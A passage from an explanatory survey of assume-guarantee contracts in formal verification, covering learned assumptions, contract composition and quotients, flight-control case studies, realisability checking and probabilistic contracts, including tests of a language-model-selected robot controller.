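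Two assumptions are harder to learn than one because a failed check does not show which of them is wrong. Suppose premise 1 fails on a sequence that *g*₂ allows, followed by an action of *M*₁ that *g*₁ forbids. Making *g*₂ forbid the sequence would fix this, and so would making *g*₁ allow the action. Abd Elkader's algorithm records the choice as an "either-or" constraint. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then finds the smallest pair of automata that meets all the constraints so far. If the property is true, the final pair has the fewest states of any pair that satisfies the rule.

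Abd Elkader compared this with the non-circular learning loop on 14 cases, with a limit of 1,800 seconds each. The circular method finished all 14 and the non-circular one finished 10. These are the largest cases of each system:

| System | Circular: time | Circular: states in *g*₁ and *g*₂ | Non-circular: time | Non-circular: states in *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 309 s | 6 | over 1,800 s | over 207 |
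| Chiron, 5 event handlers | 34 s | 4 | 33 s | 122 |
| Client and server, 9 clients | 250 s | 12 | 725 s | 2,816 |
| Mars rover, 4 users | 1,221 s | 11 | over 1,800 s | over 1,210 |

The circular rule's assumptions are far smaller in every row, but its advantage in time is less certain. The non-circular assumptions for Chiron have the same sizes that Păsăreanu and colleagues reported without their improvement, so the comparison was probably with the older loop. With the improvement, and on an older computer, the non-circular rule had taken 184 seconds on the gas station and 1,194 on the rover, using the same division into two parts. Checking the whole system at once had taken less than two seconds in both cases. The circular rule therefore gives shorter proofs, but these cases do not show that it makes it possible to verify larger systems.

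### Systems with no fixed size

L\* can only learn a set that a finite automaton can recognise. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to programs that calculate with numbers, where the weakest assumption may be too complicated for any finite automaton. The method still always finishes if the program is correct. If the program is incorrect, the method tries to repair it. In the paper's example, one program reads a password of at least four digits and another encrypts it by doubling it. A password of 2⁶³ becomes 2⁶⁴, which is too large to store. The method adds the condition that the password must be below 2⁶³, then proves that the repaired program is correct. Most of the paper's test cases needed between two and five rounds of checking and repair.

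Another difficulty arises with protocols that must work for any number of participants, since checking three or four of them does not prove anything about five. The usual proof relies on an *inductive invariant*, a statement that satisfies three conditions:

1. It is true at the start.
2. If it is true before a step, it is true after the step.
3. It implies the property one wants to prove.

Inductive invariants tend to be long because every step of every component must preserve them. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) give each component a contract and look for a separate local invariant for it. Only that component's steps have to preserve the local invariant, and only while the component's assumption holds. Joining all the local invariants with "and" produces an inductive invariant for the whole system.

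Their running example is a simplified protocol for committing a change to a database. Several resource managers each report when they are prepared, and a transaction manager then tells them all to commit, or tells them to abort. A resource manager that has not yet prepared may also abort without being told. The property is that no resource manager commits while another aborts. The proof uses two statements that the transaction manager guarantees and the resource managers assume:

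- If anyone has received an order to commit, everyone has prepared.
- If anyone has received an order to abort, no one has received an order to commit.

Suppose one resource manager has committed and another has aborted. The first statement implies that the one that aborted had prepared, so it can only have aborted because it was told to. The second implies that nobody was told to commit, which is a contradiction. The argument holds for any number of resource managers, however the transaction manager tracks them.

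Dardik and Kang tested the approach on the full version of this protocol, called Two Phase Commit, and on an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB. The MongoDB protocol is similar to Raft, a well-known method for keeping several servers in agreement. They found evidence that looking for local invariants can be more efficient than looking for one global invariant. No existing automatic method could find an invariant for the MongoDB protocol, but they found one semi-automatically. Their contracts combine in the non-circular way, and they leave circular rules to future work.

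## Contracts as objects that can be combined and divided, 2001 to 2026

The learning loop finds an assumption for a component that already exists, but a company that orders a component from a supplier needs both the assumption and the guarantee before anyone builds it. Lamport had accepted that a component meant for an unknown environment needs a contract, but in 1997 he saw little demand for this. Demand came from industries that assemble products from many manufacturers' parts. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) describes companies struggling to integrate these parts, and cites recent high-profile recalls of cars and avionics as evidence of how difficult system design has become. For these companies, a contract is a specification that engineers can compare with, combine with or divide by other contracts.

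### From single calls to whole behaviours

Bertrand Meyer based the programming language Eiffel on an approach he called design by contract. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares calling a piece of code with hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but doesn't have to deliver a package that is too heavy. In a program, the client's obligation is a precondition and the courier's is a postcondition, like the *P* and *R* of a Hoare triple. A broken precondition means a bug in the calling code, and a broken postcondition means a bug in the code it called.

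Meyer advised that if a contract makes a condition the caller's responsibility, the called code should not test it again, because every redundant check is more code that can go wrong. Programmers had often been taught instead to check everything twice, just in case.

Meyer's contracts cover one call at a time, so rules about the order of calls are awkward to express in them. Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced *interface automata* for such rules in 2001. An interface automaton describes which calls a component accepts and which it makes at each point in a run. Henzinger's lecture slides (*Interface-based Design 3*) give the example of a file that a client must open before reading and closing it. A client that opens, reads and closes the file is compatible with it, but one that opens it twice in a row is not.

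An interface automaton need not accept every input, whereas every component in Alur and Henzinger's earlier reactive modules had to. The automaton's assumption is that its environment will not send an input when the automaton cannot accept it. Two interface automata are compatible if they can work together in at least one environment.

An interface automaton combines a component's assumption and guarantee in a single automaton. *An Interface Theory for Input/Output Automata* (2006) separated them. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) then defined contracts in terms of behaviours in general, so that one theory could cover both what a component does and properties such as its timing. They published another paper on the theory in 2008. *Contracts for System Design* (2018), a long monograph by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, covers both this theory and interface automata.

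Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton (2010) state in *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress* that they use contracts to constrain, reuse and replace implementations throughout a system's life, rather than for the earlier purpose of deducing a global property.

### A contract as a pair of sets

In this theory, a contract *C* = (*A*, *G*) is a pair of sets of behaviours, where *A* contains those in which the assumption holds and *G* contains those in which the guarantee holds. A component *M* is the set of behaviours it allows, so two components running together allow the behaviours in *M*₁ ∩ *M*₂, those in both sets. Here ¬*A* is the set of all behaviours outside *A*, ∪ means "in either set" and ⊆ means "is contained in".

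A component *M* *implements* the contract if *M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*, meaning that every behaviour of *M* that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. Equivalently, *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*, meaning that in every behaviour of *M*, either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails.

*Saturating* a contract means replacing *G* with *G* ∪ ¬*A*. This doesn't change which components implement the contract, because it only makes explicit what the contract already implied. In the courier's case, that is that a 9 kg package may arrive late or never. A saturated guarantee is therefore the plain implication *A* ⇒ *G*, the reading of a contract that made the obvious circular rule unsound.

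For saturated contracts, *C*₁ *refines* *C*₂, written *C*₁ ≼ *C*₂, if *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ and *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₂. This means that *C*₁ allows every environment that *C*₂ allows and its guarantee is at least as strong, so a buyer who asked for *C*₂ can safely accept a component built to *C*₁.

Suppose a second courier accepts packages of up to 10 kg, and delivers those up to 5 kg within four hours and heavier ones within six. Anyone who needs the first courier could use the second instead, leaving aside size and price. Comparing the guarantees without saturation fails to show this, because the second courier may take six hours to deliver a 7 kg package and the first contract's guarantee is "within four hours". Saturation changes that guarantee to "within four hours, or heavier than 5 kg", which allows the slow 7 kg delivery, so the second contract refines the first.

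### Composing two contracts that depend on each other

The *composition* *C*₁ ⊗ *C*₂ is the contract of a system built from two components. For saturated contracts it is:

- **Guarantee:** *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂
- **Assumption:** (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

The system guarantees everything that each component guarantees. Its assumption holds in a behaviour if both components' assumptions hold, or if one of the components has broken its guarantee. The second condition is included because the environment need not supply what the components supply to each other. For the sensor and the fan controller, the formula gives the guarantee "the reading is never above 100 and the fan is never set above 2,000". The assumption is the set of all behaviours, so the system needs nothing from outside. The non-circular rule gives the same result.

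Now take two contracts that depend on each other. The first component guarantees that *c* is good if *d* is good, and the second guarantees that *d* is good if *c* is good. There are only four cases to consider:

| *c* | *d* | First guarantee (saturated) | Second guarantee (saturated) | Both assumptions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Kept | Kept | Yes |
| Good | Bad | Kept | Broken | No |
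| Bad | Good | Broken | Kept | No |
| Bad | Bad | Kept | Kept | No |

Both guarantees hold in the first and last rows, so the composition guarantees only that *c* and *d* are both good or neither is. Its assumption is that at least one is good. This covers the first row, where both components' assumptions hold, and the middle two, where a component has broken its guarantee. The composed contract is correct, because if at least one is good and the two always agree, both are good. The obvious circular rule would have concluded that both are good without any assumption. The composed contract includes the assumption this conclusion needs, but if only the two components can set *c* and *d*, no environment can ensure that it holds.

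The result is the same whether "good" means "always 0" or "eventually 1", although the circular argument is valid only for the first. Plain implications do not express which component failed first, so a designer who wants to use the circular argument has to build it into the guarantees. If each component guarantees that its own property holds at least one step longer than the other's, as in Abadi and Lamport's *E* ▷⁺ *M*, the composition for "always 0" guarantees that both variables stay at 0 and assumes nothing. For "eventually 1", it still guarantees only "both or neither".

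Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, prove a general result for contracts without this lag. They divide a network into groups, each with a contract that includes assumptions about its neighbours. Draw an arrow from one group to another if the first is capable of breaking an assumption that the second makes. The contracts together ensure the goal of the whole network exactly when two conditions hold:

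1. Any neighbour that meets its own specification also meets the assumptions made about it.
2. The arrows never form a loop.

The pair *c* and *d* meets the first condition but not the second. One remedy is to put both members of a loop into the same group and design them together. Designing larger groups takes more computation, while designing smaller ones means treating more of their surroundings as unknown, which makes the designs more cautious. Kanno and colleagues also note that adding a one-step lag works only if someone can build controllers that satisfy the stronger guarantee, and they know of no general method for doing this with temporal specifications.

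### Dividing a system by one of its parts

Designers often know what a system must do and already have some of its parts. The *quotient* *C*/*C*′ is the weakest contract for the missing component that makes the whole system meet *C*, given a fixed part with contract *C*′. It resembles division of numbers, where 12/3 is the largest number whose product with 3 is at most 12. For saturated contracts *C* = (*A*, *G*) and *C*′ = (*A*′, *G*′), the quotient is:

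- **Assumption:** *A* ∩ *G*′
- **Guarantee:** (*G* ∩ *A*′) ∪ ¬(*A* ∩ *G*′)

The missing component may assume that the environment meets the system's assumption and that the fixed part satisfies its contract. It must then deliver the system's guarantee *G* and meet the fixed part's assumption *A*′. The last part of the formula only saturates the contract.

In any behaviour of the complete system where *A* holds, *G*′ also holds, because the fixed part implements its contract. The missing component's guarantee then reduces to *G* ∩ *A*′, so the system meets its guarantee *G* and the fixed part's assumption *A*′ holds. The argument is not circular, because *G*′ is saturated and the fixed part therefore satisfies it in every behaviour, including those where *A*′ fails. If the missing component violated *A*′, this would not make *G*′ fail and so would not release the component from its own guarantee.

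The weakest assumption that the learning loop looks for is a similar idea, but its purpose was to verify an existing component rather than to specify a new one. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) trace the missing-component problem to 1983 work on communication protocols and credit the formula to Incer Romeo and colleagues in 2018. According to *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, industry generally handles the problem with rules of thumb.

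Suppose a web service must respond within 100 ms. Its database takes at most 60 ms per request, provided it receives at most 50 requests a second. The front end, which receives the users' requests and queries the database, does not exist yet. The quotient for the front end is:

- **Assumption:** the database takes at most 60 ms, or receives more than 50 requests a second.
- **Guarantee, when the assumption holds:** the total time is at most 100 ms, and the database receives at most 50 requests a second.

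The front end has to allow for the database taking the full 60 ms, which leaves 40 ms for its own work. The order to the supplier therefore requires the front end to use at most 40 ms and send at most 50 requests a second.

Subtraction gives the first clause, but the second is easy to forget because it does not appear in the requirement for the whole service. Damera and colleagues call such a clause a *preservation obligation*, because the new component must preserve the conditions its neighbours rely on. A supplier who knew only about the 40 ms might send every query twice and use whichever answer came back first. With 30 user requests a second, the database would then receive 60 queries a second, and its 60 ms guarantee would no longer apply.

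Testing the front end with a simulated database that always answers within 60 ms would not reveal the problem, because the simulation's response time does not depend on any assumption the front end could violate. But the obligation concerns only what the front end sends, so once someone has written it down, a test can check it by counting requests. Damera and colleagues apply the method to a robot controller written by a language model.

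### Computing the operations

The formulas are short, but applying them directly can give results that are awkward to use. The quotient above includes the total response time, which depends partly on the database, while a supplier needs a requirement on the front end alone. Because the database may take any time up to 60, replacing "database time plus front-end time is at most 100" with "front-end time is at most 40" eliminates the database time. A large system may have hundreds of such variables to eliminate.

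Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) observed in *Pacti* that the theory of contracts had advanced further than the algorithms for using it, and presented a tool to compute the operations efficiently. Pacti's contracts can use linear inequalities such as those in the web service example. Besides composition, quotient and refinement, the tool computes *merging*, which combines several contracts for the same component. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes this as fusing different viewpoints on a design. For example, one team might specify a component's timing and another its power use.

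To eliminate a variable from a requirement, the tool looks for a statement that is strong enough whatever value the variable takes, as with the 40 ms limit. To eliminate one from a fact about the finished system, it looks for a statement that follows from what is known. For example, if the database takes at most 60 ms and the front end at most 40 ms, the total is at most 100 ms, and a user of the service does not need to know how the time is divided.

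Pacti originally could not handle statements about behaviour over time. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, added a form of temporal logic called GR(1). Its formulas combine conditions that hold at the start, always, or infinitely often (liveness properties). Existing tools could check whether a designer's temporal contracts fitted together, but Narter and colleagues knew of no method for computing a composition or quotient that contained only the variables at a component's interface.

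Their example is an emergency-braking system in which a supervisor chooses a speed based on the distance to an obstacle. One second later, the vehicle's speed is within 0.5 m/s of that command. The speed in metres per second must never exceed the distance in metres minus 1, which keeps a metre of clearance over the next second. Dividing this requirement by the vehicle's contract limits the supervisor's command to at most the distance minus 1.5. With an obstacle 5 metres away, the vehicle may travel at up to 4 m/s, so the command may be at most 3.5 m/s.

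The vehicle's contract also assumes that commands stay between 0 and 6 m/s and that the supervisor commands motion infinitely often. The quotient formula turns both assumptions into preservation obligations for the supervisor, and the second is a liveness property.

Liveness assumptions about the outside world also need care. The example is based on an earlier study, which assumed separately that urgent conditions would be absent infinitely often and that warning conditions would be absent infinitely often. Traffic could satisfy both assumptions by alternating between urgent and warning forever, and the car would never move. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that both conditions are absent at the same time infinitely often.

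Removing a variable exactly can produce a formula that GR(1) cannot express. In those cases, their method gives an approximation that is safe to use but may be stricter than necessary. When they compared part of their method with an exact one based on automata, theirs was slower if there were many variables to remove or few liveness conditions, and faster otherwise.

### Contracts in a flight control system

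Aerospace engineers were using contracts before tools could compute quotients. *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2012) introduced AGREE, a tool developed with the avionics company Rockwell Collins. Engineers write a contract for every component in a model of the system's architecture, and AGREE checks whether the contracts at each level imply the contract of the level above. If they do, the company can give each contract to a supplier as a specification.

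AGREE performs *n* + 1 checks on a system with *n* components. One check per component shows that the component's assumption follows from the system's assumption and the components' contracts. The last check shows that the components' guarantees imply the system's guarantee. Where components depend on one another, AGREE orders them, as McMillan's rule orders properties.

Cofer and colleagues' example is a flight control system that must never command a sharp change in pitch, even if a component fails. Its left and right guidance systems exchange data and depend on each other. Letting each rely only on the other's earlier steps was enough to avoid circular reasoning. Each component's contract was between half a page and a page long, and the model checker proved this level of the design in about five seconds.

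*Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) applied contracts to a more realistic case, a flight control system that NASA designed for a simulated transport aircraft. The contracts covered five types of component and contained 32 guarantees. Four identical computers send signals to each actuator, which moves a control surface on the aircraft. One guarantee for the whole system was that the average of the four signals stays within fixed limits however many computers fail.

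The proof depends on how the working computers compensate for failed ones. A failed computer sends 0, and the others multiply their signals by 4 divided by the number still working. With two working, each may send up to twice the normal limit. The four signals then add up to at most four times the normal limit, so their average is still within it. On a laptop, AGREE proved the contract of the whole system from the contracts of the four computers in 7 seconds, and the contract of each computer from those of its parts in 115 seconds.

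These times do not include writing the contracts, which took much of the effort. One original requirement was that the system "shall detect and mitigate" faults, which is too vague to prove. Others referred to pilots' ratings of how easily an aircraft handles. Backes and colleagues replaced these with precise properties, such as the limit on the average signal, that the aircraft must have to meet the original requirements. An aircraft could have all of these properties and still handle badly, so the proof does not establish that it meets the original requirements.

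The proof also depends on the actual software satisfying the lowest-level contracts. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) explains that AGREE assumes these contracts hold, so someone has to verify them separately. An error in one can make the result for the whole system wrong. In one case, Backes and colleagues compared a component's design with its requirements and found a mismatch in how it chose between disagreeing sensors. The engineers decided the design was right and changed the requirement.

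### Contracts that nobody can implement

Two of the flight control requirements contradicted each other. One set a signal's multiplier to 0 if the actuator command had failed, and the other set it to 1 if the data link between the computers had failed. Both failures can happen at once, and then no value satisfies both requirements. The engineers who wrote the requirements and those who translated them into logic all missed this. They corrected it by giving the first requirement priority.

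A contract is *consistent* if at least one behaviour satisfies it. These two rules are consistent because they conflict only when the two failures coincide. A contract is *realisable*, which is a stricter condition, if some component can give a permitted response at every step, whatever inputs the assumption allows. Backes and colleagues give the example of a component that receives a whole number and must output exactly half of it as a whole number. This contract is consistent, because the component can answer an input of 2 with 1, but it is not realisable, because an input of 3 has no correct output.

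*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a classroom exercise that shows how easy it is to write contracts nobody can implement. Six teams of four graduate students each wrote contracts for the two parts of a microwave oven's software and used them to prove three safety requirements. All six teams completed the proofs, but only one team's contracts could be implemented.

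One team required the remaining cooking time to fall while the oven was cooking, and to stay the same while the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a button. No behaviour satisfies both guarantees when the oven is cooking with the keypad enabled and untouched, so the proof doesn't cover that situation, and a dangerous fault there would go unnoticed. In the extreme case, a component with no behaviours at all implements every contract, because it has no behaviour that could violate one. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) calls this component non-implementable.

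Gacek and colleagues found a similar conflict in the contracts for a medical infusion pump, so the problem was not limited to students. The pump had to deliver nothing in two of its modes, but during a serious alarm it had to deliver at a rate that might be above zero, even in those modes. They also warn that engineers trying to complete a proof can end up changing component requirements until no component can meet them. This is a serious weakness of the method, because stronger guarantees make the system-level proof easier even when they are impossible to meet.

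Gacek and colleagues built a tool that checks realisability. It answered correctly for 18 of 20 contracts, each in under two seconds, and ran out of time on the other two. No tool can settle every case when variables can take infinitely many values. Suppose a counter must go down by one at every step and never fall below 0. A counter that starts at 1,000 can take 1,000 steps, and a higher start allows more, so a search of any fixed length finds a starting value that works, even though no starting value works forever.

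The front end's contract may also be unrealisable. Suppose every response needs a new database query, and users send 80 requests a second. The front end must then either send the database more than 50 requests a second or let a queue build up until responses take longer than 100 ms. The contract is still consistent, because the front end can meet both limits when users send only 30 requests a second. Changing the contract for the whole service to assume at most 50 user requests a second fixes the problem.

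A contract may also depend on information that the component doesn't have. The exact quotient allows the front end to take 65 ms whenever the database takes only 35 ms. But if the front end does its work before querying the database, it has no information about which queries will be quick. The 40 ms limit is stricter than the quotient, but the front end can meet it without that information.

The quotient formula does not make this adjustment, because it deals only with sets of behaviours and not with the information available to a component when it acts. Damera and colleagues therefore have an engineer rewrite the quotient in terms of signals that the new component can observe, and then check that the result refines the original. Before giving the requirement to a language model, they also wrote their own controller that met it.

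## Contracts that hold only with some probability, 2010 to 2026

Under the definitions so far, a component that breaks its guarantee in one behaviour out of a million does not implement its contract. Radio links, ageing hardware and software trained on examples rarely meet that standard, so engineers can only ask how often they keep their guarantees. Engineers can combine these rates into one for the whole system, but small failure rates add up, and each rate applies only to the mix of inputs on which it was measured.

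### The chance that some component fails first

The argument about which process fails first, used earlier to show that *c* and *d* stay at 0, also works with probabilities. Suppose the safety guarantees of *n* components together imply every component's assumption, with the usual one-step lag. Let *εᵢ* be the probability that, during a run of the system, component *i* breaks its guarantee even though its assumption has held up to that point.

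The first component to fail in a run does so while its assumption still holds, so every run with a failure counts towards at least one *εᵢ*. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that at least one component fails is at most *ε*₁ + … + *εₙ*.

If each of twenty components fails in this way in 1% of runs, the failure rates add up to 20%, so the system works in at least 80% of runs.

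This bound holds however the failures are related. The true figure is 80% if no two components fail in the same run, about 82% if the failures are independent (0.99²⁰ is 0.818), and 99% if all twenty components fail in the same 1% of runs. The worst case and the independent case are close only because failures are rare. If each component were 90% reliable, the figure under independence would be about 12%, and the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative.

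The 82% figure holds even without independence if each component succeeds in 99% of the runs in which all the earlier ones succeeded, because multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the exact result. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, favour this calculation for agents based on language models, with separate checks on an agent's plan, its surroundings and its physical movements. They warn that if several of these checks rely on the same language model, a single fault may make them all fail together. Assuming independence then underestimates the reliability of a system that needs every part to work, but dangerously overestimates the reliability of backups. Two reviewers who each miss 1% of errors will both miss one in 10,000 if they are independent, but may both miss one in 100 if they are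 copies of the same reviewer.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that corrects the sum by adding back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but as printed it is not a valid lower bound on the probability that the system is safe. Suppose three layers always fail together, in 10% of runs. The simple sum gives a bound of 70%, the corrected formula gives 100%, and the true probability is 90%. Adding back the probabilities for only two of the three pairs always gives a valid bound, which in this example is exactly 90%.

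Estimating the *εᵢ* from logs requires a rule for deciding which component each failure counts against. Damera and colleagues use one for their simulated warehouse robot, which must reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker. They count a failure against a component only if its assumption had held at every step up to and including the failure. If the robot's controller breaks an assumption of the perception system and the perception system then fails, they count the failure against the controller.

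### Reliable on which inputs?

A proof covers every behaviour that meets the assumption, however common or rare, whereas a measured reliability is an average over the test inputs. Suppose a component fails on 0.1% of easy inputs and 9.1% of hard ones. If a tenth of the test inputs are hard, its measured failure rate is 1%. If a new neighbouring component then sends it hard inputs half the time, its failure rate rises to 4.6%, although the component has not changed and every input still meets its assumption.

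Inputs that break the assumption are a bigger unknown. If the test contained none, a component could score 99% and still fail on every one of them. The score can also mislead if the contract is read as a plain implication, because every run where the assumption fails then counts as a success. A component whose assumption held in 2% of runs, and which failed in half of those, would score 99%. Its *εᵢ* is 1% in that system but could be 50% in one where the assumption always holds.

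The figures in the sum must therefore come from the running system, or from tests with the same mix of inputs. This weakens the separation between checks, because a component gets many of its inputs from its neighbours, and changing one neighbour can alter the mix.

Damera and colleagues tested a controller for the warehouse robot that a language model had selected under a requirement that left out the neighbours' assumptions. It kept the worker safe in all 30 ordinary runs. They then searched for difficult conditions that still satisfied every neighbour's contract, with errors in the position estimate and the worker's reported location both pushed towards their permitted limits. In 6 of 22 runs under these conditions, the robot came too close to the worker, once to within 0.14 m. This is not an estimate of how often the robot would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers had looked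 for conditions that would expose the problem, but it does show a risk that the 30 ordinary runs had not revealed.

Conditions can also drift after testing. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts in which a small violation of the assumption causes only a proportionally small loss in the guarantee. These contracts require a measure of how far a behaviour is from meeting the assumption. Such measures exist for times and physical signals, but not yet for the meaning of a language model's plan.

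### Rules that carry probabilities

Adding up failure probabilities often overestimates the system's risk of failure, because a component may still perform well when its assumption fails. *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) presented rules that can account for this. It gave the first fully automatic method for part-by-part checking of systems that combine random events with choices that have no known probability, such as the order in which components act.

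They attach a probability to each half of the contract. The triple {*A* ≥ *a*} *M* {*G* ≥ *g*} means that, however the open choices are made, if *A* holds with probability at least *a*, then *G* holds with probability at least *g*. The simplest rule is the non-circular one with these probabilities added: from {true} *M*₁ {*A* ≥ *a*} and {*A* ≥ *a*} *M*₂ {*G* ≥ *g*}, infer {true} *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ {*G* ≥ *g*}.

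In the paper's example, a controller shuts down a device when it detects a problem. It should send a warning first, but 20% of the time it doesn't. The device always powers down correctly after a warning, and does so 90% of the time without one. The assumption *A*, that the warning comes before the shutdown, therefore holds with probability at least 0.8. The device fails in at most 10% of the 20% of cases without a warning, or 2% of all cases, so the system works with probability at least 0.98. Adding up failures would guarantee only 0.8, because it counts every missing warning as a system failure.

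To check the second premise, the method searches for a way to make the open choices so that *A* has probability at least 0.8 and the device fails with probability above 0.02. If there is none, the premise holds. This search is a linear programming problem that can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model, which includes the device, the assumption and the property but not the controller.

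A longer version, *Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013), extends the rules to liveness properties and expected values of quantities such as waiting time. An assumption can now be, for example, that a component is certain to send a request eventually and that the expected wait is at most five seconds. These rules require fairness, meaning that every component keeps taking steps. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues added the method to PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, and verified several models that were too large to check whole.

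Their circular rule, with the probabilities left out for readability, has three premises:

- Premise 1: {true} *M*₂ {*A*₁}. The second component guarantees *A*₁ in any environment.
- Premise 2: {*A*₁} *M*₁ {*A*₂}. The first component guarantees *A*₂, assuming *A*₁.
- Premise 3: {*A*₂} *M*₂ {*G*}. The second component guarantees *G*, assuming *A*₂.
- Conclusion: {true} *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ {*G*}.

Each component relies on the other, but the reasoning starts from a property that *M*₂ guarantees on its own, then goes through *M*₁ and back to *M*₂. Because these steps form a chain, they need no induction over time. This reasoning suits a client that always sends well-formed requests and can then rely on the server's replies. It does not directly cover *c* and *d*, where neither process can guarantee anything useful until the other has.

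Without the first premise, the rule would be unsound again, and the counterexample with two unconstrained components would still apply. Each component guarantees that "*x* is always 0" has probability at least 0.9, on the assumption that it has probability at least 0.9, even though *x* is 5 in every run.

### When the probabilities are unknown

These rules need exact probabilities for the random events in each component, which engineers rarely know. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) replaces these probabilities with formulas containing unknown parameters, such as the error rate of a sensor. Each check then finds a region of parameter values for which its premise holds, and the conclusion holds wherever the regions overlap.

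Their introductory example is a message that passes from a sender through a channel to a receiver. They suppose that three checks have succeeded for every parameter value of interest:

- The sender suffers a collision with probability below 0.1.
- If so, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
- If so, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

The whole system therefore delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. The receiver's figure already accounts for failures of the sender and the channel, so there is no need to subtract anything for them.

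The overlap may leave out parameter values for which the system meets its requirement. In a smaller example with parameters *p* and *q*, the separate checks establish the result when *p* is at most 0.1, whatever *q* is. Analysing the whole system shows that the result holds for any *p* up to 0.25. But whole-system analysis becomes much harder when parameters are unknown, so it may only be possible to find a smaller region. Mertens and colleagues also prove that if raising a parameter never lowers the probability of success in either component, it never does so in the combined system. It is then enough to check the lowest value of that parameter. They had not yet implemented the method.

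A parameter has one fixed value throughout a run. An extended version, *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026), also considers probabilities that may vary within a range from step to step, perhaps in response to what has already happened. The rules still work if the set of possible probabilities is *convex* (has no gaps or dents) and the variation may depend on the whole history. They do not carry over directly if each probability must keep the value it first takes.

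They also do not carry over to a common shortcut for combining ranges. Suppose two independent components each succeed with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The shortcut multiplies the endpoints, which gives each of the four joint outcomes a range of 0.16 to 0.36. Those ranges allow a probability of 0.34 that both components succeed and 0.34 that both fail, which is impossible if the components are independent.

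### Proving some conditions and testing the rest

All these rules need a model of each component's inner workings, and a trained neural network does not provide a usable one. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines three kinds of evidence: proofs for components that are simple enough, tests in simulation for those that are not, and assumptions such as a manufacturer's specification. The proof-checking program Lean verifies the proofs, and Pacti computes many of the contract operations.

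Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound on the probability that a run satisfies the contract, and a level of confidence that this bound is correct. The confidence level is needed because an unlucky set of tests may make a component look better than it is. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, their composition holds with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, because the bounds on their failure probabilities again add. The confidence levels multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent, but this assumption makes little difference. Two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined confidence of about 99.8% with it and at least 99.8% without it.

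Their main example is a car that brakes automatically to keep its distance from the car in front. It takes the median of three distance readings:

- The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough.
- The laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy in clear weather.
- The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee.

If the radar and the laser are both accurate, so is the median, whatever the camera reports. This proof covers 35% of the simulated conditions, so all the testing can go to the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, the perception system was accurate with probability at least 95.59%. The researchers assumed a probability of 99% for the brakes, which gives at least 94.59% for the whole car at 99.8% confidence. Eight hours of testing without the proof gave 91.55%, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes.

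The published counts suggest that the proof was not the only reason for this gain. In the tests over all conditions, perception failed in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. If it never fails in the 35% of conditions that the proof covers, it must fail in about 9.4% of runs in the other conditions. But in the tests of those other conditions, it failed in 197 of 3,643 runs, or 5.4%, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Either the simulated sensors did not always meet the guarantees that the proof assumed, or the two sets of tests differed in some other way.

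A second example, a drone that flies along a wall in the wind, is easier to interpret because it never failed in either set of tests. Testing alone gave 1,752 clean runs and a bound of 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. With a proof covering 53% of conditions, only 1,738 of 3,718 sampled runs had to be simulated, and the bound rose to 99.81%. The proof halved the upper bound on the failure rate for about the same amount of simulation. The proofs for the car took a long time to write by hand, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes.

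Vin and colleagues argue that after a change, only the changed components need new tests. Proofs about the unchanged components do still hold, because they cover every run. But test results depend on the mix of runs that produced them. A new braking controller may change how often the car gets close to others, and so what its sensors see, in which case the old sensor tests may no longer apply. The test results also apply only to the simulated car.

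### How many clean trials are enough

The drone's figures follow from a calculation that Damera and colleagues also use. If a component fails with probability *ε* in each trial, *N* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. For a small *β*, such as 0.05, we reject every *ε* for which the probability of all *N* successes is below *β*. The largest remaining *ε* is 1 − *β*^(1/*N*), and we can claim with confidence 1 − *β* that the true failure rate is no higher.

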